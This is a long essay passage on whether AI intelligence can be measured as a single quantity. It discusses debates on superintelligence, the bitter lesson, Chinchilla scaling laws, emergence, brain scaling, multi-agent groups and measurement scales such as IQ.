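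Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". He argued that Einstein's hope that a world government would save humanity from self-destruction would have been no wiser if he had thought of it in seconds. Pinker also doubted that speed would help much in science, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra element in a theory multiplied the possibilities by ten, searching a thousand times faster would only extend the search to theories with three more elements. Aaronson answered that this changes the example, because the simulated Einstein already has Einstein's talent for skipping most of the bad theories and gains speed as well.

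Aaronson's argument is stronger on this point, but it does not refute another point Pinker made. Faster thinking does not shorten particle accelerator experiments or clinical trials, so scientists who think a thousand times faster will not make science progress a thousand times faster. That limits what a superintelligence could accomplish, but it is not a reason to think that one could not exist.

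In the second exchange, Pinker compares "superintelligence" with "superpower". We can list Superman's powers and would recognize him if we saw him, and engineers have built machines that fly and machines that see with X-rays. But those machines rely on separate technologies, and there is no single bodily trait called superpower that could be increased until a person had all of Superman's abilities. Aaronson responds with an imagined sceptic from the nineteenth century, who asks why anyone would expect one device to play music, keep a calendar, send messages to friends and do difficult calculations. The sceptic would have been right that each job was hard, but a single device now does them all.

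Pinker's most practical argument was that AI had advanced one problem at a time. He wrote that self-driving cars had succeeded because of engineering aimed specifically at driving, and that the techniques behind other recent successes were useless for many other problems. That was a reasonable view in 2022, but it fits the end of 2026 less well, when a single model can both design electronic devices and write games. Such a model looks more like Aaronson's general-purpose device than a collection of gadgets, though it does not establish that one model will do everything.

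Aaronson also asks what happens when devices can do everything important that people can do, and do it much better. He is comparing people and devices one task at a time, with a goal and an environment specified for each, as Pinker requires, so his question doesn't depend on any scale of intelligence.

The philosopher Tim Crane objects to the scale on different grounds. He told Arnold (2026), in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, that "intelligent" is a term of evaluation, like "moral" or "rational". Someone who thinks unintelligently is still thinking. When we call someone's thinking intelligent, we are judging how well they did it, by standards that depend on the context. Someone with little talent for mathematics may have sharp insight into other people. Crane concludes that intelligence has no hidden nature for AI researchers to discover and build. He also denies that there is a scale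 with a bacterium at the bottom and the philosopher David Chalmers at the top, or any such thing as superintelligence.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) supports Crane's starting point. It classes intelligence as a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, and gives health as another example. We can use health to test how far Crane's argument goes. Health has no natural unit, and doctors could disagree about whether a runner with asthma is healthier than an inactive person with good lungs. But one patient can be healthier than another in every respect that anyone cares about. Similarly, Crane's premise gives us a reason not to expect a natural scale of intelligence, but it does not rule out a machine that thinks better than people by every standard people use. His rejection of superintelligence therefore needs a further argument.

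### Groups and tools

Comparisons between people and machines also assume that we know what counts as part of each. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, argue that intelligence belongs to an agent in a context, never to an agent alone. The context may include tools, surroundings and other agents. They adapt a well-known example about a man with Alzheimer's disease finding his way around Manhattan. With a notebook of directions, he does well. Without it, he takes wrong turns but eventually reaches the museum because the streets form a regular grid. In a forest, without his phone, he can only wander. He is the same man in all three cases, but his ability to navigate changes with what is around him.

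Their other example compares Fred, a master maker of stone axes in the Stone Age, with George, who pushes buttons in a factory in the year 3000. George produces far better tools with much less effort and would beat Fred on any modern intelligence test, but he would be hopeless in Fred's world. Imagining both men raised from infancy in George's world doesn't settle who is more intelligent, because Fred's success depended partly on his family's access to apprenticeships and his willingness to obey a master for years, and these might be of no use there. Barack and Jaegle conclude that we can compare intelligence only for a particular task in a particular context, and that AGI in the strict sense is impossible.

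Barack and Jaegle consider the objection that an AI better than the smartest human at every human task would prove them wrong. They answer that the world would have changed by then. People would have the AI among their tools, so it would be unfair to compare it with people who lack it. But we could still compare a person using the AI with the AI working alone. If the person added nothing, the intelligence of the pair would be little comfort. Barack and Jaegle's own story comes close to this, because George's factory keeps making parts, though less efficiently, when he stops paying attention.

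A similar argument concerns groups. No individual could design and build an airliner, but a company can. QOSHE's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026) argues that human intelligence is mainly social and collective, and objects on that ground to claims that AI is about to surpass us. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that Bostrom also counts firms, countries and humankind as a whole as things that can be intelligent. A forecast that AI will surpass "humans" should therefore specify whether "humans" means one person, a company or everyone together. Including groups raises the standard for AI, but AI systems can form groups too. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) allows that a single superintelligence could consist of millions of copies of a system working in parallel.

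### Two readings of the same results

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces many disagreements about AI to unstated assumptions about what intelligence is. In the paper's terms, realists think intelligence is one universal capacity that systems approximate more or less closely. Pluralists think it is many capacities, each tied to a context, with no common measure.

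One test case is the desert ant, which finds its way back to a distant nest by keeping track of the distances and directions it has travelled. This method suits an empty desert but would work very poorly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. A realist thinks ants and people use different means to solve the same problem of planning a path under uncertainty. A pluralist replies that observers have applied the label "path planning" to two different activities.

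Researchers split the same way over AI. If larger models improve steadily on many tests, realists see them approaching general intelligence, while pluralists see developers getting better at tests that people chose. When a model fails at long-term planning, realists expect engineers to supply the missing part, while pluralists suspect a basic mismatch between the model and a human mind. A scaling curve cannot settle the matter if both sides can explain it. Results that the two sides predict differently would be more useful, such as how a model does on unfamiliar tasks that nobody chose with AI in mind.

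Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a problem with strict pluralism. If every way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, then nearly every species that has survived is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that pluralists ask about other properties instead, including how dangerous one system is to others. Many researchers take an intermediate position, for example by reporting a separate score for each subject along with an overall ranking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are not strict pluralists either, since they apply one definition to all minds and agree that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

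### Better than people at everything

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. He challenges the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a gorilla, an octopus and a squirrel. No scientific evidence supports any such ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but its other abilities are much weaker than ours.

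Kelly's squirrel example also shows that comparisons on one dimension make sense. If a system can be better than people on one dimension, it could in principle be better on all of them, as C was better than A and B. "Smarter than humans" would then have a clear meaning, even without weights or a single scale.

To rule out such a system, Kelly needs his further premise that all design involves trade-offs. He compares a general mind to a Swiss army knife, which does many things fairly well but none very well. He also points out that although machines as a class have long beaten people at physical tasks, no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

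A designer with a fixed budget does face this trade-off, but a bigger budget or a better design can improve everything at once. A modern phone outdoes a desktop computer, a calculator and a portable telephone from the 1980s at their own jobs. Even if a general system always loses to the best specialized machines, it could still surpass people at everything, because people are generalists too. Kelly's observation about physical machines is stronger evidence, since two centuries of industry have not produced a counterexample. But that may reflect a lack of demand, since few customers want a crane that can also thread a needle.

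By August 2026 Kelly had become more cautious. In *Without a theory of intelligence*, Kelly (2026) writes that nobody knows whether intelligence has one dimension or many, or how to measure it. That is a reason to distrust confident forecasts, including his earlier prediction that no single system would do everything better than humans do.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar but more modest prediction that people will probably keep some advantages for as long as human and artificial minds have different designs. This is plausible, but it concerns the future of engineering and does not follow from their case against the linear model. Different designs give each side its own strengths at first, but machines might still match the human strengths as they improve.

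An AI might matter as much as forecasters expect without being better than people at everything. Alexander doubts that a very large, well-designed model would be smarter than people in every way, since people are not smarter than chimpanzees in every way, but he expects it to be smarter in enough ways for the comparison to seem apt. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same comparison in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, though they deny that intelligence is a simple amount and concede that extra computing hardware may not always produce more of it. They point out that human intelligence also has many limitations, yet it got people to the moon. These complications give no reason to expect AI to stop near the human range. The gap between people and chimpanzees illustrates what a higher level of intelligence could look like, but it does not show whether enlarging current models would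 produce one.

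## The view that enough quantity becomes a difference in kind

The case for scaling rests largely on the history of AI. Researchers who built human knowledge into their programs repeatedly lost to people who used simpler methods and more computing power. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a program through rewards for good results), wrote the best-known summary of this history.

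### The bitter lesson

Sutton argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods able to use more computing power have won in the long run, and by a large margin, because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. A researcher with a fixed amount of computing power does best by adding knowledge of the subject, but more becomes available in little more time than a typical project takes.

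Most computer chess researchers had tried to program a human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when massive search beat Kasparov. They complained that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people played. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, where programs also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, some entrants supplied their programs with facts about words and the human vocal tract. They lost to entrants using statistical methods that used more computation and less of this knowledge.

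Sutton concludes that built-in knowledge helps at first, then stops helping, and eventually gets in the way. He argues that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, so researchers should build in only search and learning, the methods that would let AI agents "discover like we can."

These victories were all in narrow fields, so they don't show that more computing power leads to general intelligence. They are evidence against Pinker's picture of AI as a series of separate gadgets, because the same two methods worked in several fields. But a general method can still produce a narrow system, as learning by self-play did in Go.

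One can also accept the lesson without wanting to scale up language models, which learn from what people have already written. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast, Sutton puts such models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed have founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience.

### Altman's logarithm

Sam Altman makes a more direct claim about current models in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*. He says that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, which are mainly data and computing power. He adds that it appears developers can spend any amount of money and get continuous, predictable gains.

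The formula by itself is discouraging for investors. If the first step costs $1 million and each later step costs ten times as much as the last, the sixth costs $100 billion. Altman's other two observations explain why he expects the spending to continue anyway. The price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, so work that costs $1,000 today would cost $1 in three years. He also thinks the economic value of each equal step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially.

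He supports the claim about prices by citing a 150-fold fall in the price per token (a word or part of a word) between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. He gives no figure for the claim about value. The difference in kind would have to come from value, because a logarithm rises smoothly and has no point at which narrow intelligence becomes general.

### What a scaling law predicts

The scaling laws that Altman cites predict loss, not intelligence. The best-known comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted this formula to the results:

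L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7. No model can get a loss below E, because even a perfect predictor can't always guess the next word. The second term is the extra loss from too small a model, and the third is the extra loss from too little text.

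The DeepMind team used its results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. For Chinchilla, the second term is about 0.083 and the third about 0.163, which gives a loss of about 1.94. Gopher, an older DeepMind model, had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Training it took roughly as much computing power, but the formula gives it a higher loss, about 1.99. As predicted, Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, and developers stopped using nearly all their extra computing power to make models larger.

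Ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text would lower Chinchilla's loss from 1.94 to about 1.81. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so this would take about a hundred times as much computing power. Another hundredfold increase in computing power would lower the loss to about 1.75. Each hundredfold increase therefore removes about half of the loss that remains above the floor.

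Lowering the loss from 1.94 to 1.81 raises the probability that the model assigns to the right token, taking a geometric average, only from about 14% to about 16%. But even a small model can guess many words well from the words just before them, so much of the remaining improvement has to come from harder words, where a good guess takes knowledge or reasoning.

In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered the data from a graph in the DeepMind paper and fitted the formula again. Their *Chinchilla Scaling* raised the floor to 1.82 and the exponents to about 0.35 and 0.37. With the new constants, the loss of a Chinchilla-sized model is about 1.97, and a model with ten times more of both inputs gets about 1.89. Small errors in a fit can matter a great deal in extrapolation. The two versions are close at Chinchilla's size, but the old one predicts that the larger model will reach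 1.81, which is below the new floor.

Both versions are now mostly of historical interest, because they cover only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *From AGI to ASI*, a report by fourteen Google DeepMind researchers first released in June 2026, says later stages have started to use as much computing power as the first, or more. In those stages, models practise on artificial tasks and learn from carefully selected data.

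### From better prediction to new abilities

A falling loss matters to this debate only if it brings new abilities. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish the weak scaling hypothesis, that loss falls predictably with computing power, from the strong one, that new cognitive abilities appear as the loss falls. They consider the weak version easy to test but uninteresting on its own.

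Even the weak version allows very different rates of progress. In the simplest scaling laws, loss is proportional to computing power raised to a negative exponent, and researchers have found exponents from −0.07 to −0.35 for different tasks. Halving the loss takes about seven times as much computing power at −0.35 and about 20,000 times as much at −0.07.

The main argument for the strong version comes from Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, whom Rushing and Gomez-Lavin quote. He says that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. Suppose the training text includes physics exercises with their answers. A small model might learn that "the ball lands after" usually comes before a number and the word "seconds". A model has to calculate the number to predict it correctly in exercises it has never seen. Learning to do this would barely change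 the loss on the whole text, but it would give the model a new ability.

This is the scaling side's best answer to the abacus objection, and it resembles a network's change from memorizing sums to carrying digits. But Rushing and Gomez-Lavin point out that although training may favour the simplest summary that predicts the data, researchers only assume that this summary is something like a simulation of the physical world. A model could also lower its loss by learning many more small facts and habits of phrasing, and the total loss does not distinguish between the two.

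### More is different

The physicist Philip Anderson gave the general idea its most famous statement in *More Is Different* (1972), which argued against the belief that all science is just applied particle physics. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws, but he denied that people could work out from those laws what large collections of particles would do. He argued that new properties appear at each level of complexity and that studying them takes new concepts.

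One of his examples compares ammonia with sugar. An ammonia molecule is a tiny pyramid that turns inside out about 30 billion times a second, so it has no lasting orientation. Some sugar molecules, with about forty atoms, have a left-handed and a right-handed form, and in practice they never flip between them. Handedness is therefore a stable property of these sugars, though the same laws govern ammonia and sugar.

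A random network is simpler, and we can calculate exactly where it changes. If we join pairs of nodes at random in a network of a million, 450,000 links give each node 0.9 links on average, because every link has two ends. The nodes then form small clusters, and even the largest holds well under 1% of them. With 550,000 links, or 1.1 per node, one giant cluster holds about 18% of the nodes. With a million links, or two per node, it holds about 80%.

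The mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed in 1960 that the change comes at an average of one link per node. Suppose the giant cluster holds a share S of the nodes, and the average number of links is c. A node is outside the cluster if none of its links leads into it, and in a large network the probability of this is e^(−cS). The share of nodes outside is also 1 − S, so:

1 − S = e^(−cS)

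When c is 1 or less, the only solution is S = 0, so there is no giant cluster. When c is 1.1, S can also be about 0.18, and when c is 2, it can be about 0.80.

The threshold exists because the effect of a link depends on the other links. A link between two clusters of ten nodes creates 100 new pairs of nodes that can reach each other, while a link between two clusters of 10,000 nodes creates 100 million. An extra abacus rod has the same effect however many rods are already on the frame. Rods do interact a little, since adding 1 to 999,999 causes six carries, but each carry is the same operation and the carries don't combine into a new one.

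The weights in a neural network depend on one another more than the rods of an abacus do. A unit that detects something useful has no effect on the answer until later units use it, so one change in the weights can make others far more valuable. Scaling a network could therefore have thresholds, and the abacus is a poor model of that process.

The network example doesn't show that scaling a model will produce general intelligence, though. The threshold depends on the number of links per node, not on the number of nodes. A network with a billion nodes and 0.9 links per node still has no giant cluster, and adding more nodes at the same ratio would never produce one. Nobody has an equation that identifies which quantity would have to increase to produce general intelligence, or how much of it is needed. Interaction can also make things worse, as when a few more cars turn flowing traffic into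 a jam. And researchers dispute whether the abilities of AI models appear suddenly.

### The scaled-up primate brain

Brains may be a closer comparison, because in at least one case a larger brain went with a very different range of abilities. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues estimated neuron numbers by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension and counting the cell nuclei in samples of it. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), she reports that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex. That is about as many as expected for a primate brain of that size, so she describes the human brain as a linearly scaled-up primate brain.

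Primate brains have an unusually efficient design. Among rodents, species with more neurons also have larger neurons, so a rodent with as many neurons as a human, about 86 billion, would need a brain weighing about 35 kilograms. A human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms. By Herculano-Houzel's estimate, a chimpanzee has about 28 billion neurons, roughly a third as many as a person. If the difference between chimpanzees and people comes mainly from tripling the number of neurons in the same basic design, quantity has already produced something very like a difference in kind.

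But animals with more neurons aren't always more intelligent. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, though nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. People have many more neurons in the cortex than elephants do, but one published estimate for the long-finned pilot whale is 37 billion cortical neurons, more than twice the human number. A brain's design and how the animal uses it evidently matter too. Even if a human brain has the number of neurons expected for its size, it could still differ in important ways, such as its wiring or how long it takes to mature.

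The main reply to the biological argument is that language and culture account for most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees. People had brains of about the modern size for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed or wrote. The achievements that most obviously set us apart came later, as each generation added to what earlier ones had learned. *From AGI to ASI* likewise credits recent gains in human ability mainly to accumulated knowledge and the division of labour. It notes that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to hunt or farm to survive, even if he had every relevant book.

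Brain size remains part of the explanation despite this reply, because an animal needs a suitable brain to acquire a culture. In the 1940s and 1950s the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee named Viki in their home like a human child, and she learned to say about four words. Chimpanzees are badly built for speech, so this understates what they can learn, but no ape has acquired a full human language by other means either. Perhaps a larger brain took our ancestors past a threshold for language, and culture accounts for the rest of the difference between humans and other apes.

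Language models start with a huge stock of human culture in their training text. If most of the human advantage over apes came from that stock, enlarging a model may not repeat the jump from ape to human, because the model already has that benefit. If the advantage came from the ability to add to the stock, a larger model might still cross an important threshold. In either case, a single jump in one evolutionary line is weak evidence about what happens to a different design at a larger scale.

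### Whether scaling is enough

*From AGI to ASI* takes the case for scaling further than Altman's essay does and is more open about the difficulties. The paper is about the route from AGI to superintelligence. It defines AGI as roughly median human ability on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as the ability to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on a single problem.

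The optimistic part starts from three trends. Each year, computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, investment in hardware grows by a factor of about 2.5, and better algorithms have the same effect as roughly tripling computing power. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to a tenfold increase in "effective compute" a year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

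The effect of that ten-billionfold increase depends on which formula we use. By Altman's logarithm, it would add ten steps of intelligence, the same as any other ten-billionfold increase. If we put the whole increase into the original Chinchilla formula as extra parameters and text, the loss falls from 1.94 to about 1.70, just above the floor of 1.69. After that, a model could hardly get better at predicting text, however much it grew. Further gains in ability would have to come from another kind of training.

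*From AGI to ASI* also qualifies the bitter lesson. If intelligence is largely search, more computing power should mean more intelligence. But according to the report, brute-force search fails outside toy problems, and it fails even in chess. The large gains have come from searching more efficiently, by learning which moves to ignore. Sutton can reply that programs learned this by using more computing power, but someone still had to find the learning method.

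The report says there is fairly broad agreement that the current recipe is not enough even for AGI. Researchers are trying to add a better working memory, the ability to keep learning after training, and more reliable decision-making. High-quality text may also run out later this decade. The report suggests that simulations and improved versions of models' own output could make up the shortage, but Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake".

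Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's contributors, raises a deeper doubt that he calls the abstraction barrier. A model trained on as much text as today's models, but with no science from Newton onward, would lack the concepts of calculus, gravitation and electromagnetism. It seems very unlikely that it could reason its way to general relativity without them. Current models learned these concepts from people. If they can only recombine concepts they were given, scaling would make them extremely good at human ways of thinking but would not take them beyond those.

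The thought experiment sets a hard test, since no single person got from pre-Newtonian science to general relativity either. That progress took a society a very long time, and it required instruments and experiments as well as thought. A fairer test would give the model a laboratory and let its successors build on its results. But the speed of experiments would then limit progress, as it would for Aaronson's fast Einstein.

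### Faster minds, more minds and better minds

Extra computing power can make an AI system think faster, run more copies of it, or produce a better system, and these improvements are easy to confuse. On Roitblat's chessboard with two missing corners, a faster computer or a thousand copies would only get through the arrangements of dominoes sooner, while a better system would notice from the colours of the squares that the dominoes can't cover the board.

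After describing intelligence as a logarithm, Altman turns to the number of agents. He asks the reader to imagine a software agent that works like a fairly junior colleague, who needs much supervision and doesn't have the biggest new ideas, and then to imagine a million of them. Together they might transform the software industry, though none would be more intelligent than the first.

*From AGI to ASI* states that running more copies does not make an individual model more intelligent, but argues that this may not matter. If millions or billions of human-level systems each ran far faster than a person, it would be hard to deny that the whole was superintelligent. AI systems also have advantages over human organizations, since developers can copy a system with everything it has learned, and identical systems can share what they learn directly. On this view, the main question is whether computing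 power can keep growing for long enough. The report estimates that the computing cost of a fixed task falls at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten.

More copies help most when they can work separately and there is a way to recognize a good answer. If one attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and a computer can identify the correct one. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are not fully independent, and more attempts don't help at all if the chance of success is zero. Many jobs also include steps that have to happen in order. When those steps make up a tenth of the work, no number of copies can finish the job more than ten times as fast as one copy.

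The futurist Ramez Naam (2026) doubts that large groups of AI agents will be enough to create superintelligence. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, published in October, he argues that extra agents add a lot of speed but much less intelligence, meaning the ability to solve harder problems. In the experiments he reviews, the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as the number of agents grows, and may stop. Studies that predict an intelligence explosion assume far larger gains.

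Naam also cites figures from OpenAI, whose researchers each used 124 times as many tokens but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. By his tentative estimate, the feedback loop in which AI improves AI is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. He admits he has less experimental data than he would like and expects to revise his conclusions. Some of the extra tokens may also have improved the experiments without increasing their number.

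Other experiments support his view that much depends on the task. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* reports large gains from adding agents to tasks that divide into parallel parts, but diminishing returns or even worse performance on tasks whose steps must be done in order. In NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, groups of 4 to 128 agents worked on one artificial task, and performance peaked at 16 agents and then fell. That peak is specific to the task, model and way of communicating, but the decline shows that a larger group can perform worse even when cost is ignored.

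*Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) shows one way this can happen, in an Anthropic experiment where four agents had to reach a decision together. All four had evidence pointing to the wrong option, while only one or a few knew the facts that favoured the right one. Groups from most model families chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of runs. A single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time, so the difficulty lay in sharing and trusting information rather than in reasoning from it.

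One model, Mythos 5, did much better in the same experiment, at about 85%, and Azhar and Warren do not know why. Its success suggests that more capable models can also work better in groups, so results from today's agents may be a poor guide to what later ones could do together. Developers may also start training agents to work in teams, as Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicts. Epoch AI adds that groups do better by making good use of more tokens, which costs more, so a fair comparison should give the single agent the same budget as the group.

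In *AI Colonies Are Coming*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa (2026) is more hopeful about groups, arguing that the frontier of AI is now what a colony of models can accomplish together, not what each can do alone. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem supports him, since many people credit it to a large swarm of agents. Naam's argument allows for such successes, particularly on problems that agents can divide among themselves, but he doubts whether copies of today's models could keep making breakthroughs on the hardest problems. In an introduction to Naam's article, the blog's host questions how much the limits of swarms matter while the underlying models are still improving so steadily.

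## Whether intelligence is an amount or only a ranking

People who describe AI models as improving steadily, exponentially, or more slowly than before are making claims about the size of the gaps between models. We can't work out those gaps from a ranking, just as we can't work out from the finishing order of a race how many seconds separated the runners. So even if everyone agreed on how to rank minds, that would not settle whether intelligence comes in amounts.

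### Hardness, temperature and length

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by what their numbers mean. An ordinal scale gives only an order. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which scratches which. Topaz is 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10, so the two steps look equal. But by other measures of hardness, as Brock notes, corundum is about twice as hard as topaz, and diamond is about four times as hard as corundum. Changing the three numbers to 8, 20 and 1,000 would lose no information, because the order would stay the same.

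On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal steps stand for equal differences, but the zero is arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* warns that an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 140 and 86, and 140 is only about 1.6 times 86. Comparisons of differences, however, hold on both scales. The steps from 30 °C to 60 °C and from 60 °C to 90 °C are equal, and each is 54 degrees in Fahrenheit.

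A ratio scale also has a true zero, so "twice as much" has a fixed meaning. Length has such a scale, so a plank twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in inches. Temperature has one too, the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero. On that scale the object at 60 °C is only about 1.1 times as hot as the one at 30 °C.

Stevens identified each type of scale by the changes we can make to its numbers without losing information. We can multiply the numbers on a ratio scale by a positive constant, which only changes the unit. On an interval scale we can also add a constant, which moves the zero. On an ordinal scale we can make any change that keeps the order. He classed intelligence scales as ordinal, like the scale of mineral hardness, although he thought intelligence scales were meant to approximate interval scales.

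### The step that Michell says psychology skipped

The psychologist Joel Michell argues in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997) that an attribute must have additive structure to be measurable, which means that larger amounts of it consist of smaller ones. Length has this structure. If two lengths differ, a third makes up the difference. Two lengths add up to the same total in either order, and three add up to the same total however we group them. Two more conditions rule out gaps in the range of lengths. It follows mathematically from these conditions that any length is some number of times any other, which is why units work. Nationality is an attribute without additive structure.

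An attribute can have additive structure even if joining objects doesn't add their amounts of it. Combining two cups of water at 40 °C does not make water at 80 °C, but temperature is still a quantity. Scientists had to establish its structure indirectly.

Michell therefore separates the scientific task of finding out whether an attribute has additive structure from the instrumental task of building procedures to measure it. He argues that the scientific task comes first, and that psychologists skipped it from the beginning.

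In 1860 Gustav Fechner proposed measuring the intensity of sensations by counting just noticeable differences, the smallest changes in a sound or a light that a person can detect. He treated each difference as a unit and assumed that the units add up. Johannes von Kries replied that nobody can say what it would mean for one pain to be exactly ten times as strong as another.

Michell shows that Fechner could have tested his assumption. Suppose a listener hears seven sounds, numbered 1 to 7 from quietest to loudest. She judges the step from 1 to 2 equal to the step from 5 to 6, and the step from 2 to 3 equal to the step from 6 to 7. If differences in loudness add up, she must also judge the step from 1 to 3 equal to the step from 5 to 7. She might not, so the assumption could turn out to be false.

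Charles Spearman, who began the statistical study of general intelligence in 1904, tested his theory by examining how many abilities lay behind people's scores. These tests could not have shown whether any of those abilities was an amount.

Michell blames Stevens for making this neglect respectable. Stevens defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules, so any consistent rule produces a measurement of some sort. Shalizi, reviewing Michell's book *Measurement in Psychology*, points out that social security numbers would then be measurements of people. When Michell looked up the definition of measurement in 44 books in a university's psychology library, 39 followed Stevens's pattern, and none resembled the definition physicists use.

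Michell's survey is evidence about what psychologists were taught. It does not show that intelligence lacks additive structure, and he argued in 1997 that nobody had done the work needed to find out whether it does.

### Why an IQ of 140 is not twice an IQ of 70

A modern IQ score measures how far a person is from the average of a reference group. Test designers usually set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15. Someone with an IQ of 140 is therefore 2.67 standard deviations above average and outscores about 99.6% of people. Someone with an IQ of 70 is two standard deviations below average and outscores about 2%.

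The designers could just as well have set the average at 500 and the standard deviation at 100. The same two people would then score 767 and 300, and the first score would be 2.6 times the second. With an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, they would score 2.67 and −2, and it would make no sense to call one score "twice" the other.

Equal differences between scores may also not reflect equal differences in ability. The steps from 100 to 115 and from 115 to 130 are each one standard deviation. But test designers adjust the scores to fit a bell curve, so the two steps would be equal even if the second required a much larger increase in ability than the first.

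Early IQ scores gave more reason to say "twice", because testers divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100. A ten-year-old who scored 140 did as well as an average fourteen-year-old, and one who scored 70 did as well as an average seven-year-old. The first child's mental age was twice the second's, but that doesn't mean the first child had twice the ability, just as an average fourteen-year-old is not twice as tall as an average seven-year-old.

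In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) described how testers arrived at mental ages. A tester would adopt a puzzle for age twelve if, say, 60% of twelve-year-olds could solve it and only 20% of eleven-year-olds could. A year of mental age thus depended on which children passed which puzzles. Lippmann warned that because the results are numbers, people easily mistake such a test for something like a ruler.

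A year later, in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, the psychologist Edwin Boring gave his famous definition, "Intelligence is what the tests test." He meant it only as a starting point, to use until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it, though Brock thinks it conceded that nobody could say what the tests scored. Boring also compared intelligence to power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time. Power is measured on a ratio scale, so Boring was assuming what Michell wants psychologists to establish.

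### Four models and three growth curves

Brock's essay, published on 2 December 2026, applies Michell's argument to AI. He thinks his objection holds however intelligence is defined, because nobody has justified the assumption that it comes in quantities. Altman's phrase "linearly increasing intelligence" has a meaning only if equal steps on some scale are equal amounts of intelligence. Brock suggests that the school grades Aschenbrenner uses may mark developmental changes that children happen to go through in order, rather than distances along one scale.

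A small example shows what is at stake. A company releases one model a year, and everyone agrees that each is more intelligent than the last. Three researchers score the models on scales that respect this order:

| Scale | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Third | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 |

Intelligence is growing steadily on the first scale, doubling every year on the second, and growing ever more slowly on the third. If we have only the ranking, none of the three researchers is wrong.

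On every scale, model 4 is the best so far and each release beat the one before it. Which year brought the biggest improvement depends on the scale, and comparisons of averages can too. If one team built models 1 and 4 and another built models 2 and 3, their models' average scores are equal on the first scale. The first team leads 4.5 to 3 on the second scale and trails 2.75 to 3.5 on the third.

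A better scale would support more claims:

| Claim | Ordinal scale | Interval scale | Ratio scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 4 is more intelligent than model 3 | Meaningful | Meaningful | Meaningful |
| The yearly gains are getting larger | Not meaningful | Meaningful | Meaningful |
| Model 4 is twice as intelligent as model 3 | Not meaningful | Not meaningful | Meaningful |

We can check the last two rows by adding 10 to every score on the second scale, which an interval scale allows. The scores become 11, 12, 14 and 18. Each gain is still twice the previous gain, but no model's score is twice the previous model's.

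Forecast dates also depend on the scale. Suppose a human expert outranks all four models. The first researcher might score her 5.5 and the second 10, and both scores put her above model 4. Extending the steady trend, the first researcher would predict that model 6 will be the first to pass her. Extending the doubling, the second would predict that model 5 will score 16 and pass her a year earlier, and the ranking gives no reason to prefer either date.

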